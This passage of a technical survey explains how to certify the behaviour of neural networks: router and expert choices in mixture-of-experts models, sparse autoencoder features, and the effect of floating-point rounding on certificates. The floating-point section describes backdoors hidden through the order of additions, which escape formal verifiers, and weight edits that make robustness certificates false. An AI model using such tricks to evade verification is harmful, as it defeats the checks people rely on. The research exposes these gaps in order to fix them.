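For clustering, the assumption is that no further run of the network, on any valid input, would change the extracted graph of states and transitions. The evidence for this is much stronger for binary addition, where the graph reached its final form after 4 of 100 sample runs, than for decimal multiplication, where it kept changing until run 1,870 of 2,000.

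For concentrated columns, the assumption involves a margin. If the network behaved exactly like the extracted machine, h would have a 1 for the current state and 0 everywhere else. The leakage is the sum of the absolute differences between the actual h and this ideal vector. The margin is the smallest lead that the correct action has over any other when h is ideal. The network takes the same actions as the machine if, at every step of every valid run,

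margin > leakage + 2 × (rounding error per score)

All the matrix entries lie between 0 and 1, so leakage can reduce one score's lead over another by at most the size of the leakage. Rounding error counts twice, as in the half-gap rule, because it can lower the leading score and raise the other. With a margin of 0.9 and a rounding error of 0.001, for example, the actions are safe while the leakage stays below 0.898.

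Leakage is hard to bound over runs of unlimited length. In the networks for binary arithmetic, every column has more than 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ of its weight on one entry, so the margin is almost 1. At each step, the entry for the correct state keeps at least that share of its value. In exact arithmetic, the leakage is twice the total share lost, so it is guaranteed to stay below the margin for about 5.8 million steps. The longest addition test takes more than eight times that many steps.

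This calculation assumes that the lost share never returns. In practice some of it does, because two states can lead to the same next state, and the leakage may well stay small forever. But the update is linear, so it doesn't shrink errors at every step as the flat ends of the logistic function do. If every column had exactly one 1 and the arithmetic preserved it, there would be no leakage, but the network would then be the extracted machine itself.

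### Stable wrong answers

Like a wide score gap, stability is not evidence of correctness. The band induction proves that a network follows the automaton its weights encode, even if that automaton is wrong for the task. Some recent certificates are for states that give wrong answers.

*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that solve a puzzle by repeatedly applying the same update to a hidden state and then decoding the state into an answer. The puzzle doesn't change between steps, so the state can settle at a fixed point. A fixed point is attracting if all sufficiently close states converge to it. Once the state has settled at an attracting fixed point, further computation can't change the answer.

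In one collection of failures from full-size models, 239 Sudoku puzzles and 42 mazes ended in wrong states that had almost stopped changing, and another 512 updates corrected none of them. In most of the Sudoku failures, however (4,073 of 4,320), the state was still changing.

These results are numerical, but Shi and colleagues have proofs for smaller models. They trained six networks, with hidden states of 256 or 512 numbers, on 4 × 4 Sudoku and looked for puzzles on which the network settled at a wrong answer. They then added a guessed digit to the puzzle by gradually changing the network's numerical representation of the input from the original version to the one with the guess. In some cases, the attracting fixed point at the wrong answer met a repelling one along the way and both disappeared, which is called a fold.

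A fold also explains the drift in the three-state example. At H = 6, during a long run of 0s, unit A's value has an attracting fixed point at 0.12 and a repelling one at 0.35. As H falls, these points meet and vanish, so at H = 5 nothing stops the value from rising. Unlike the fold in the Sudoku networks, which removes a wrong state, this one removes a correct state.

To certify a fold, Shi and colleagues put a small box around its estimated position and use interval arithmetic to prove that the box contains exactly one fold. They also prove that errors shrink in every direction except the one in which the two fixed points meet, and that every state in the box decodes to a wrong digit in some cell the puzzle left blank. Of 54 candidates, 51 passed every check. In one of them, four cells had wrong digits, and each wrong digit led the alternatives by a margin of more than 7.2.

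So for inputs just before the fold, the network has an attracting fixed point with a wrong answer. These inputs blend two puzzles and may not represent a real puzzle. Shi and colleagues numerically traced this fixed point back to the wrong answer on the original puzzle, but did not prove the connection.

The network also doesn't always find the solution when one wrong fixed point disappears. Shi and colleagues restarted the networks from the original wrong state with the input just past the fold. When the guessed digit was correct, 31 of 42 runs reached the solution, 10 ended at a different wrong answer, and one still gave the original wrong answer.

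## Can the choice of experts or features in a language model be certified?

A verifier can certify a single router's choice of experts exactly, because the router's scores are usually a linear function of the hidden vector it receives. Bounding how far that vector can move after many layers is much harder. Recent methods for language models therefore rely on random sampling or estimated constants, and their results are not proofs. Similar problems arise with sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's hidden vectors using a few selected features.

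### From the router's scores to its input

A mixture-of-experts router usually stores one weight vector wⱼ for each expert and multiplies it by the token's hidden vector h to get that expert's score. Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, runs the k = 4 highest-scoring of 60 experts in each of its 24 layers, so it chooses experts 24 times per token.

By the half-gap rule, the chosen experts stay the same if every score moves by less than half the score gap g. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, convert this into a limit on how far h can move. If h changes by e, expert j's score changes by wⱼ·e, which is at most ‖wⱼ‖‖e‖. The choice is therefore safe if

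‖e‖ < g / (2 maxⱼ ‖wⱼ‖)

They first subtract the average of all the expert vectors from each one. This shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change, but it usually makes the longest vector shorter and the limit larger.

Suppose a router picks two of three experts, A, B and C, whose vectors are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1). At h = (2, 1) the scores are 5, 4 and 3, so the router picks A and B, and the gap between B and C is 1. The formula gives a limit of 0.22 with the original vectors and 0.67 after subtracting their average from each.

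The true limit is 1. Expert B leads C by 1, and their vectors differ by (0, 1), so h must move by at least 1 before C catches up. Expert A leads C by 2, and C needs a move of 2 to catch it. In general, the limit is the smallest value of

(sᵢ − sⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

over every selected expert i and unselected expert j, where s stands for the scores. This is the same formula that gives the distance between two competing scores within an activation region. A linear router has only one region, so here the formula is exact everywhere. For Qwen1.5-MoE, it requires comparing 4 × 56 = 224 pairs per token and layer.

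A small average error in h does not guarantee the right experts. Labzin and colleagues tried to predict each router's input from the previous router's input in OLMoE, a model that runs 8 of 64 experts. Their predictions explained 70% of the variance in a two-number summary of the input and 49% in the full version with 63 numbers. But the short summary recovered only 32% of the experts the model had chosen, while the full version recovered 70%.

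### Routes through many layers

A change in a model's input passes through attention and other experts before it reaches a later router, and it can grow on the way. A whole route can be certified by comparing the original run with a disturbed one. As long as both runs have used the same experts, they have passed through the same functions, so a Lipschitz constant Lₜ for layer t, with its experts fixed, limits how much the distance between the runs can grow in that layer.

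Let δₜ be a bound on the distance between the runs at layer t, and let rₜ be the router's limit from the previous formula, taking the smallest value over all tokens. No route changes if δₜ < rₜ at every layer, where

δₜ₊₁ = Lₜδₜ + eₜ

The term eₜ covers any error the layer itself adds, such as rounding error. The proof resembles the one for the pattern radius. If a route changed, the distance at the first layer where this happened would have to be at least rₜ. This is impossible because all earlier routes agree, so the distance there is at most δₜ, which is less than rₜ.

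The condition is harder to meet in deeper models. If each layer can double the distance but adds no error, and every rₜ is 0.2, a starting distance of 0.01 can grow to 0.16 at the fifth router and 0.32 at the sixth, so the certificate covers only the first five. Covering 24 routers would require a starting distance below 0.000000024.

*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) derives conditional bounds on the final error of routed computations with several steps. The bounds account for changes in expert selection and errors in the surrounding components. The paper also shows that lowering the average error per step can raise the final error. In one example, a computation adds three learned numbers with weights 1, −2 and 1. The correct numbers are ½, −1 and ½, so the result should be 3. Replacing three separate estimates with their average lowers the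 mean squared error per number from 1 to 5/6. But with these weights, three equal numbers always add up to 0, so the mean squared error of the result rises from 6 to 9.

### Measured stability and proved stability

A router can be designed so that its scores react less to the size of its input. Yang, Togo and colleagues (2026), in *L2R*, replace the linear router with one that first reduces h to a much shorter list of numbers q, in some cases only two. Each expert has a learned anchor vector kᵢ of the same length, and its score is

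φ(‖q‖) · ψ(‖kᵢ‖) · cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between q and the anchor. The function φ always lies between two fixed values, so an unusually large q can't inflate the scores without limit as it can in a linear router. The function ψ reduces the influence of differences in anchor length.

Such limits alone do not make a route stable. Dividing every score by 10 makes the scores change ten times more slowly, but it also shrinks the gaps between them equally, so the same disturbances change the route. L2R's limits concern the lengths of the vectors, and the direction of q can still change quickly when q is short. A move of 0.1 turns a vector of length 10 by at most 0.6 degrees, but it can reverse a vector of length 0.05. A certificate for this router would therefore also need a lower bound on the length of q.

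In experiments, Yang and colleagues trained language and image models with this design and report better overall performance and more varied directions of q across tokens. Adding random noise to a router's input and counting route changes would also give only experimental evidence, since sampling can prove that a route is unstable but not that it is stable.

Measurements of this kind have found a lot of instability. In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) perturbed short movie reviews given to Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and found that more than half of the tokens in a layer switched to a different set of experts.

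### CertMoE

CertMoE tries to show that the k selected experts stay within a larger pool of Z experts, and that the model gives the text the same label when it can use only that pool. The selection can change within the pool. The perturbation set contains every text that differs from the original in at most d words.

CertMoE uses a form of randomized smoothing, which replaces a single run of a model with a vote over many random versions of the input. It makes copies of the text and hides a random 20% of the words in each. In every layer, each copy votes for the k experts that its tokens use most. An expert's vote share is the fraction of copies that vote for it.

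Now suppose that d of the text's n words change, and that each copy leaves s words visible. The fraction of possible copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. All other copies look the same before and after the change, so their votes are the same too. An expert's vote share can therefore move by at most βΔ, where β is the fraction of the affected copies that vote for the expert, before or after the change, whichever is larger.

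The pool is safe if the lowest share among the top k experts exceeds the highest share outside the pool by more than 2βΔ. This is the half-gap rule with a wider gap. With k = 2 and shares of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the gap between the second and third experts is 0.1, so the top two are safe only if each share moves by less than 0.05. A pool of three leaves only the fourth expert outside, so the relevant gap is the 0.5 between the second and fourth experts, and each share can move by almost 0.25.

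CertMoE next disables every expert outside the pools and applies the same kind of vote to the label. The certified radius is the largest number of changed words that passes both the routing test in every layer and the label test. CertMoE estimates the vote shares from 500 random copies, so they can be wrong. It allows a 5% chance of failure for all the routing tests together and another 5% for the label test, so the combined guarantee is meant to hold with at least 90% probability.

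Wang, Gao and colleagues tested 100 texts each from SST-2 (positive and negative movie reviews) and AGNews (news items on four topics). They compared CertMoE with RanMASK, which uses only the label vote. They ran three automated attacks on each certified text to try to change its label while staying within the certified radius. The table shows the percentage of texts that received a certificate and the percentage of those certificates that an attack broke.

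| Model | Dataset | RanMASK | RanMASK with CertMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | SST-2 | 94 / 33.0 | 64 / 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | AGNews | 89 / 10.1 | 78 / 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | SST-2 | 89 / 39.3 | 44 / 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | AGNews | 72 / 30.1 | 31 / 6.5 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | SST-2 | 94 / 36.2 | 38 / 0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | AGNews | 89 / 7.9 | 27 / 0 |

CertMoE issued fewer certificates, and attacks broke a smaller share of them. It took roughly twice as long as RanMASK. The share of certificates broken fell much less in one test with SelfDenoise, a method that uses a second language model to fill in the hidden words before the vote. For Qwen1.5-MoE on AGNews, attacks broke 17.9% of SelfDenoise's certificates without CertMoE and 17.3% with it.

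The size of the pool matters greatly. For Qwen1.5-MoE on SST-2, requiring the top experts to stay the same produced no certificates. A pool of 12 experts produced certificates for 64% of texts. A pool of 24 raised this only to 69%, and attacks broke 45% of those certificates.

A guarantee that holds with 90% probability should not fail this often. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute RanMASK's failures to changes in routing, but a valid smoothing guarantee applies to any function from texts to labels, including one that uses different experts for different texts. The failures more likely come from the constant β and a similar constant for the label. Both depend on a changed text that is not available to the method, and CertMoE estimates them from samples.

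In the worst case, the model gives the same wrong label to every copy that shows a changed word. If each copy hides 20% of the words, a single changed word is visible in about 80% of the copies, which is enough to overturn any majority. To rule this out, the method would have to hide each word in more than half of the copies. So the certificates can't be worst-case guarantees at the stated setting.

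The routing test is also weak because it concerns only the experts that a layer uses most across the whole text. An individual token can still choose an expert outside this pool. The restricted network has to send that token elsewhere, so it may not give the same label as the original model. CertMoE seems to work mainly as a filter that withholds certificates from texts with variable routing. The evidence for this is encouraging but limited, since the 0% in the last row of the table comes from only 27 certificates.

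### Features near the cutoff

When interpretability researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they add a selection step similar to a model's built-in router. An SAE approximates a hidden vector as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, called features, which researchers then try to interpret. Its encoder computes a score for every feature. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest positive scores as the weights, or coefficients, of those features and sets all other coefficients to zero. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, select 16 of 32,768 features for each token.

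*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) applies margins to these features. The cutoff is the lowest selected score. An unselected feature's margin is its distance below the cutoff, and a selected feature's margin is its distance above the highest unselected score. Both definitions replace a negative competing score with zero and assume that only one score moves. If all the scores can move, the selection does not change as long as every shift is smaller than half the gap between the cutoff and the highest unselected score. Every shift must also be smaller than the cutoff, so that the selected scores stay positive.

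Li studied five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two consecutive layers of a Pythia model. The nearest unselected feature was typically only 0.008 to 0.018 below the cutoff. The cutoff was 6 to 15% of the largest score.

A feature's coefficient jumps when its score crosses the top-k cutoff. With k = 2 and scores of 3, 1.00 and 0.99, the coefficients are 3, 1.00 and 0. If the third score rises by 0.02, they become 3, 0 and 1.01. In an SAE that uses a ReLU instead, every feature with a positive score is active, so a coefficient changes continuously as its feature switches on or off.

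Li tested how often such jumps happen by setting one feature's coefficient to zero at the earlier layer and recomputing the features at the next. The selection changed in 74 to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of layers. When it did, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients on average. The coefficient of such a feature typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as its score. Reducing the coefficient at the earlier layer by only a tenth still changed the selection in 19 to 25% of cases.

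In a pair of ReLU SAEs, by contrast, removing a feature made at least one other feature cross zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

### Predicting which features will change

Researchers often use an attribution graph to predict how an intervention on one feature affects others. The graph contains the derivative of each next-layer score with respect to each earlier-layer coefficient. The standard version adds the predicted changes only to the features already selected, so it misses every feature that newly enters the top k. Li's margin graph adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top k again.

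For the SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, selecting again reduced the median error in the predicted coefficient change from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Of the features that the margin graph predicted would enter, 80 to 90% did so across the five pairs and three intervention strengths.

The margin graph would be exact if the model's computation between the two layers were linear along the intervention. Li's Theorem 2 bounds the error when it is not. Let v be the vector that the intervention adds to the hidden vector at the earlier layer, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's hidden vector. Suppose that J differs from its starting value by at most L·t·‖v‖ after a fraction t of the intervention. The constant L measures curvature, meaning how quickly the derivatives change. The prediction uses the starting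 value of J throughout, so its error is at most

∫₀¹ L·t·‖v‖² dt = L‖v‖²/2

To get the score of feature j, the SAE multiplies the hidden vector by an encoder vector aⱼ and adds a constant. The error in the predicted score is therefore at most

εⱼ = ‖aⱼ‖ · L‖v‖²/2

If the graph predicts that a feature will be selected, the feature is certain to be selected when its predicted margin exceeds its own ε plus the largest ε among the features predicted to be unselected. This is because its score may be lower than predicted by up to its own ε, and a competitor's may be higher by up to that largest ε. Similarly, a feature predicted to be unselected is certain to be unselected when its margin exceeds its own ε plus the largest ε among the features predicted to be selected. When all the encoder vectors have the same length, both conditions reduce to the half-gap rule.

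For example, suppose the encoder vectors have length 1 and L = 15, about the median that Li estimated for a set of newly trained SAEs. An intervention of length 0.1 gives ε = 0.075, so the margin must exceed 0.15. Halving the intervention's length reduces the required margin to a quarter, because the error grows with the square of the length.

The theorem is rigorous, but using it as a certificate requires an upper bound on L along the whole intervention. Li computed J only at the start, middle and end, and estimated L as the fastest rate of change between any two of these points. J could change faster between them, so this estimate is a lower bound on L. Li therefore describes the check as empirical. As a precaution, the check also rejects interventions larger than a threshold chosen on separate data.

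The check accepted 59 to 87% of predicted states, where a state is whether one feature is selected after one intervention. None of the 668 million accepted states was wrong. These figures combine three intervention strengths. When Li removed a feature completely, the check accepted only 21 to 71% of states. The thousands of unselected features were also easier to certify than the few selected ones, for which the check accepted 32 to 57% of states across the three strengths. When Li removed several features together, the check accepted at most 6.7% of all states.

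A safe upper bound on L might leave very little to certify. In one test, Li applied the largest L measured for each newly trained SAE pair to all of that pair's interventions. Only 267 of 524,288 predicted selected states then had large enough margins.

Running the model again gives the exact answer for a single intervention on a single input, so a bound is unnecessary. Recomputation was also faster in Li's tests, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a data-center graphics processor, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph. A certificate would be more useful for a continuous range of interventions or inputs, which nobody can test one by one.

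The margin graph also becomes less accurate as interventions get larger. When Li removed all 16 selected features at once from the Pythia-70M pair, its median error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. Averaging the derivatives at five points along the intervention and then selecting again reduced the error to 0.124.

### Better coefficients and worse output predictions

Li also tested whether the more accurate coefficients better predict the model's output. The test used prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are". Li removed or weakened one feature at a time and measured how the correct verb's lead over the incorrect one changed. Li then put each graph's predicted coefficients into the model and compared the resulting change in the lead with the true change.

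| Coefficients put into the model | Mean error in the change of the verb's lead |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact coefficients after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

Even the exact coefficients did worse than assuming no change, so the margin graph's prediction errors can't be the main problem. The cause is the residual, the part of the hidden vector that the SAE fails to reproduce. Li's test left the residual at its value from before the intervention.

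When two features with nearly equal scores swap places, the SAE's approximation jumps from one direction to another, even if the model's hidden vector has barely moved. The residual must jump the opposite way to cancel the difference. On the public TopK pairs, the jump from entering and leaving features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the hidden vector. Leaving out the matching change in the residual therefore adds a disturbance to the model that the real intervention did not cause.

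When a router's choice flips, different weights process the token, but an SAE's selection may flip even though the model is doing almost exactly what it did before. Li's output test covers only one grammatical task and one pair of SAEs, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

Features near the cutoff also make it harder to compare SAEs. Li trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and expressed the features of one as combinations of the features of another. This reproduced 85% of the first SAE's attribution graph, measured by the squared size of its entries. The share fell to 47% when the combinations could include only the features the second SAE had selected. Adding back the tenth of its unselected features that were nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%.

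### Margins and paraphrases

Rewording a sentence can also push features across the cutoff. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether the features active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. In an SAE that selected up to 128 of 12,288 features, the features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

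They also measured how well the margin alone separates the features that drop out from those that stay. In a random pair with one of each, the feature that dropped out had the smaller margin about 73% of the time in layer 8 and 75 to 85% of the time in six other layers, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't certify that a feature will stay, because nothing limits how far a paraphrase can move the scores.

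Huang and colleagues varied k, the number of features selected, separately from the total number of features. As k rose from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, averaged over three SAE sizes. Changing the total number of features changed that share by only about two percentage points. Over the same range of k, the share of examples with a score gap below 0.01 at the cutoff rose from about 10% to 54%. The largest SAEs reproduced the model's hidden vectors more accurately as k rose, with mean squared error falling from 1.35 to 0.89, so choosing k by this error alone would favor the SAEs whose rare features are least stable.

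Training can prevent some of this loss. Huang and colleagues added a training penalty to keep the features that are active on a text ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On texts they had not used to design the penalty, it raised the survival rate of rare features by 8.8 percentage points, while the SAE's accuracy changed little.

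## Does a certificate hold on the hardware that runs the model?

A certificate proved for real-number arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs the network, because computers round the result of almost every operation. A certificate can allow for this by requiring each margin to exceed a proven bound on the rounding error. Such bounds exist for small networks that compute with 32-bit numbers. Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, and the methods that keep their chosen tokens stable rely on measured errors instead of proven bounds.

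### Rounding and the order of additions

A floating-point format stores each number as a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent that sets its scale. The float32 format has 24 digits, float16 has 11 and bfloat16 has 8. Rounding to the nearest number the format can represent changes a result by at most a fraction u of its size, where u is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) for float32, 2⁻¹¹ (0.0005) for float16 and 2⁻⁸ (0.004) for bfloat16.

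Float32 can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 2²⁴ + 1. Suppose a unit computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. If it works from left to right, the first sum rounds back to 2²⁴, so the result is 0 and the unit is off. If it cancels the two large numbers first, the result is 1 and the unit is on. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, and the split can depend on the processor, the software library and the batch size.

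In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds contain the exact output, from practical soundness, where they contain every output the deployed program can produce. Many verifiers round their lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which gives only theoretical soundness.

If a unit adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it again, every step is exact in float32, so interval arithmetic gives the single value 512. If the program starts with 2²⁴ instead, rounding discards each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. Szász and colleagues prove that if a program may add in any order, the interval misses a possible result for some sum and some order. Interval bounds are sound in practice if the program always uses one known order and the verifier follows it with the same precision and rounding rules. If the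 order is unknown, the verifier needs the order that gives the lowest result, and sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find it.

They also hid sums like this one in a digit classifier, so that an unexpected result switched on a backdoor. One such network classified 0.11% of test images correctly when a GPU processed them one at a time, and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. All ten verifier setups they tested, including β-CROWN, missed the backdoor triggered by the 512-ones sum and another triggered by a change of precision. The 512-ones backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried, but a different order of addition would activate it.

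### False certificates for ordinary networks

Those networks were built to deceive verifiers, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for failures in ordinary ones. The certificates use a Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on how fast the winning class's lead over another class can shrink as the input moves. A certifier approves a radius ε if every lead exceeds Lε. L usually overestimates the true rate, which leaves slack that might absorb rounding error.

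It does not always do so. The certifier that Murray tested has a formally verified implementation and calculates in exact fractions. Even so, for each of three image classifiers, Murray found pairs of inputs within a certified radius that the running network put in different classes. The radii were tiny:

| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| float32 | about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
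| float16 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

At the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, an attack restricted to ordinary 8-bit images found no failures in float32.

An attacker who controls the weights can change that. Murray added one million to the bias of every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and L stays the same. But neighboring float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the network loses finer detail when it runs. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. An attack broke 24 of these certificates. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks let attacks break 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued.

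### Bounding the rounding error layer by layer

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, give a bound that covers every order of addition. They use it to check small networks whose weights a language model wrote directly from a description of the task. For layer ℓ, with weights W, biases b and exact inputs h from the layer before, the error in each pre-activation is at most

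εₗ = |W| εₗ₋₁ + γₙ (|W|(|h| + εₗ₋₁) + |b|)

The first term is the error carried over from the previous layer, multiplied by |W| as the radii are in IBP. It is zero for the first layer.

The second term is the new rounding error. The expression in brackets adds the absolute values of the numbers being summed, because large numbers can leave large rounding errors even when they cancel. The factor γₙ is nu/(1 − nu), where n is the number of inputs plus one for the bias. It is slightly more than nu because each number goes through at most n roundings, whatever the order of addition. A ReLU adds no rounding and never enlarges an error, so εₗ also bounds the error in the unit's output.

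At x = (2, 1), unit 3 of the three-unit network receives inputs 3 and 1 from the first layer. Its weights are 1 and −2, and it has no bias. Here n = 3, so γ₃ is about 3u, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ in float32.

- Units 1 and 2 each combine numbers of size 2 and 1, so each has an error of at most 3γ₃, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁷.
- Unit 3 carries over 1 + 2 = 3 times that error, about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.
- Its own sum combines numbers of size 3 and 2, which adds 5γ₃, about 0.9 × 10⁻⁶.

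The total error is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Unit 3 has a margin of 1, so it stays on whatever the order of addition. If every operation rounded to bfloat16 instead, the same calculation would give an error of about 0.17, still below the margin.

The running network makes the same decision as the exact one, whatever order the terms are added in, if the exact value is farther from the threshold than ε. When two scores compete, the lead must exceed the sum of their errors. The 512-ones unit correctly fails this test. Its exact value is 512, but the absolute values of the terms in its sum add up to about 2²⁵, which gives an error bound of 1,028.

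The guarantee applies only if every multiplication and addition rounds to the nearest float32 number or uses a more precise format, without overflow or underflow. Common shortcuts violate this condition, including TF32 (a lower-precision mode on some graphics processors), automatic conversion to 16 bits, and fast convolution algorithms that calculate different intermediate values. The bound also applies only to the weights as stored, so it doesn't cover the change from converting them to another format.

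The example's true rounding error is zero because all its numbers are small integers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if the weights, inputs and biases are whole numbers and the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to at most 2²⁴, float32 calculates everything exactly, whatever the order of addition. The same holds for fractions with few binary digits if the 2²⁴ limit is counted in units of their smallest step. This result covers most of the 12 networks they certify on every input in a stated domain. One of the others, which reads Roman numerals, has weights such as 0.01 that float32 can't store exactly. Its total error is at most 0.0088, and its output rounds to the right whole number as long as the error is below 0.5.

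Precision also limits how long a recurrent network stays exact. One of the networks measures distances in a maze by adding to a running total at each step. It is provably exact in float32 for about 1.4 million steps. In a test on a 40-cell corridor, it started giving wrong answers at step 684 in float16 and at step 88 in bfloat16.

### Covering a whole ball of inputs

The example covers a single input. A certificate for a ball of inputs must replace |h| with an upper bound that holds throughout the ball, which IBP can supply. The resulting error must be smaller than the smallest margin in the ball.

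Murray corrects the Lipschitz certificate in a similar way, but limits the length of each layer's error vector instead of the error in each unit. A Lipschitz constant for the running network itself would not work, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are extremely close. The proof therefore passes through exact arithmetic in three steps:

1. The exact lead at x is at least the computed lead minus a rounding bound E₁ for that input.
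2. The exact lead at any x′ in the ball is lower by at most Lε.
3. The computed lead at x′ is lower still by at most E₂, a rounding bound that holds throughout the ball.

The class is safe if its computed lead at x over each competing class exceeds Lε + E₁ + E₂. A separate check rules out overflow. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it has no such proof.

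The corrected certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found. For five of six float32 networks, it certified 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points fewer inputs than the uncorrected version. For the CIFAR-10 network, the share of inputs certified fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, partly because its inputs have large norms compared with the certified radius. Also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic raised the share to 32.95%, because part of the rounding error could then be measured instead of assumed to be the worst case.

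The method certified nothing in float16. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network adds 3,072 products, and each operation can introduce a relative error of up to 2⁻¹¹, so the worst-case error is about 3.5 times the sum of the products' absolute values. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in float32, which should allow much tighter bounds, but Murray's theory doesn't cover this yet.

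### When two tokens are nearly tied

In greedy decoding, a language model always emits the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in both bfloat16 and float16. Between 49 and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats, depending on the model and task.

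Let z(v) be the score of token v in one format, Δ(v) the change in that score in the other format, and a the token with the highest score in the first format. If neither format has a tie for first place, the chosen token changes exactly when some other token v satisfies

Δ(v) − Δ(a) > z(a) − z(v)

For scores of 5.00 and 4.98, the choice flips if the first falls by 0.01 and the second rises by 0.02, because the difference between them shifts by 0.03, which is more than the gap of 0.02. Checking this requires the scores from both formats. If only a bound on the size of each change is known, the choice is guaranteed to hold when that bound is less than half the gap.

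Du and colleagues measured the gap between the top two scores for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 math problems. The gap averaged 0.039 at the first differing token in the 59 cases where the texts differed, and 5.733 at comparable points in the other 41. The hidden vectors just before the final scores differed by about the same amount in both groups, so whether the texts differed depended much more on the size of the gap than on the size of the disturbance.

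In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two scores were exactly equal in bfloat16. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/8 apart, so scores that differ slightly can round to the same value. The flip condition excludes such ties, and the decoder's tie rule determines the token.

A changed token becomes part of the input for every later token, so the rest of the text often changes too. Qwen2.5-3B answered 19 of 100 math problems correctly in only one of the two formats, although its totals were almost the same, 27 and 28.

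Recalculating the final scores in float32 whenever the gap was below 0.001 raised the number of identical TinyLlama texts from 41 to 63. Recalculating at every token gave only 60 identical texts, because it also changed some choices that had previously agreed. Recalculation can't help when the hidden vectors already differ too much, and it had no effect in tests with batches of eight.

### Rechecking only the small gaps

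Text can change even when the number format stays the same, because servers process several users' requests together and the batch size affects the order of additions. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared text from bfloat16 batches with text from a slower reference method that gives the same result for every batch size. Up to the first difference in each text, 0.3 to 1.3% of tokens flipped.

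MarginGate therefore accepts the batched result when the gap between the top two scores is at least a threshold τ. When the gap is smaller, it recalculates the token with a deterministic method. If the two tokens differ, it uses the recalculated one and replaces the intermediate values the model stored for that position, because later tokens depend on them.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of math problems show the trade-off:

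| Threshold τ | Tokens rechecked | Texts identical to the reference | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.14% | 97.5% | 6.9% |
| 2.0 | 11.75% | 98.3% | 18.5% |
| 4.0 | 18.56% | 100% | 29.0% |

Rechecking every token added 64.6%. The saving from rechecking only some tokens depends on the model. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 needed a threshold of 16 and rechecks on half of its tokens. This took longer than an existing method that rechecks every token.

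The 100% is a test result, not a certificate. Chu and colleagues chose the smallest threshold they tried that left no differences in their test texts. Under the half-gap rule, the threshold τ would give a certificate if it were at least twice a proven bound on how far any score can move, but they only measured these movements. The largest in the calibration data for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.91, which suggests a threshold of about 1.81. Yet 1.7% of texts still differed at a threshold of 2.0, so 0.91 was not an upper bound.

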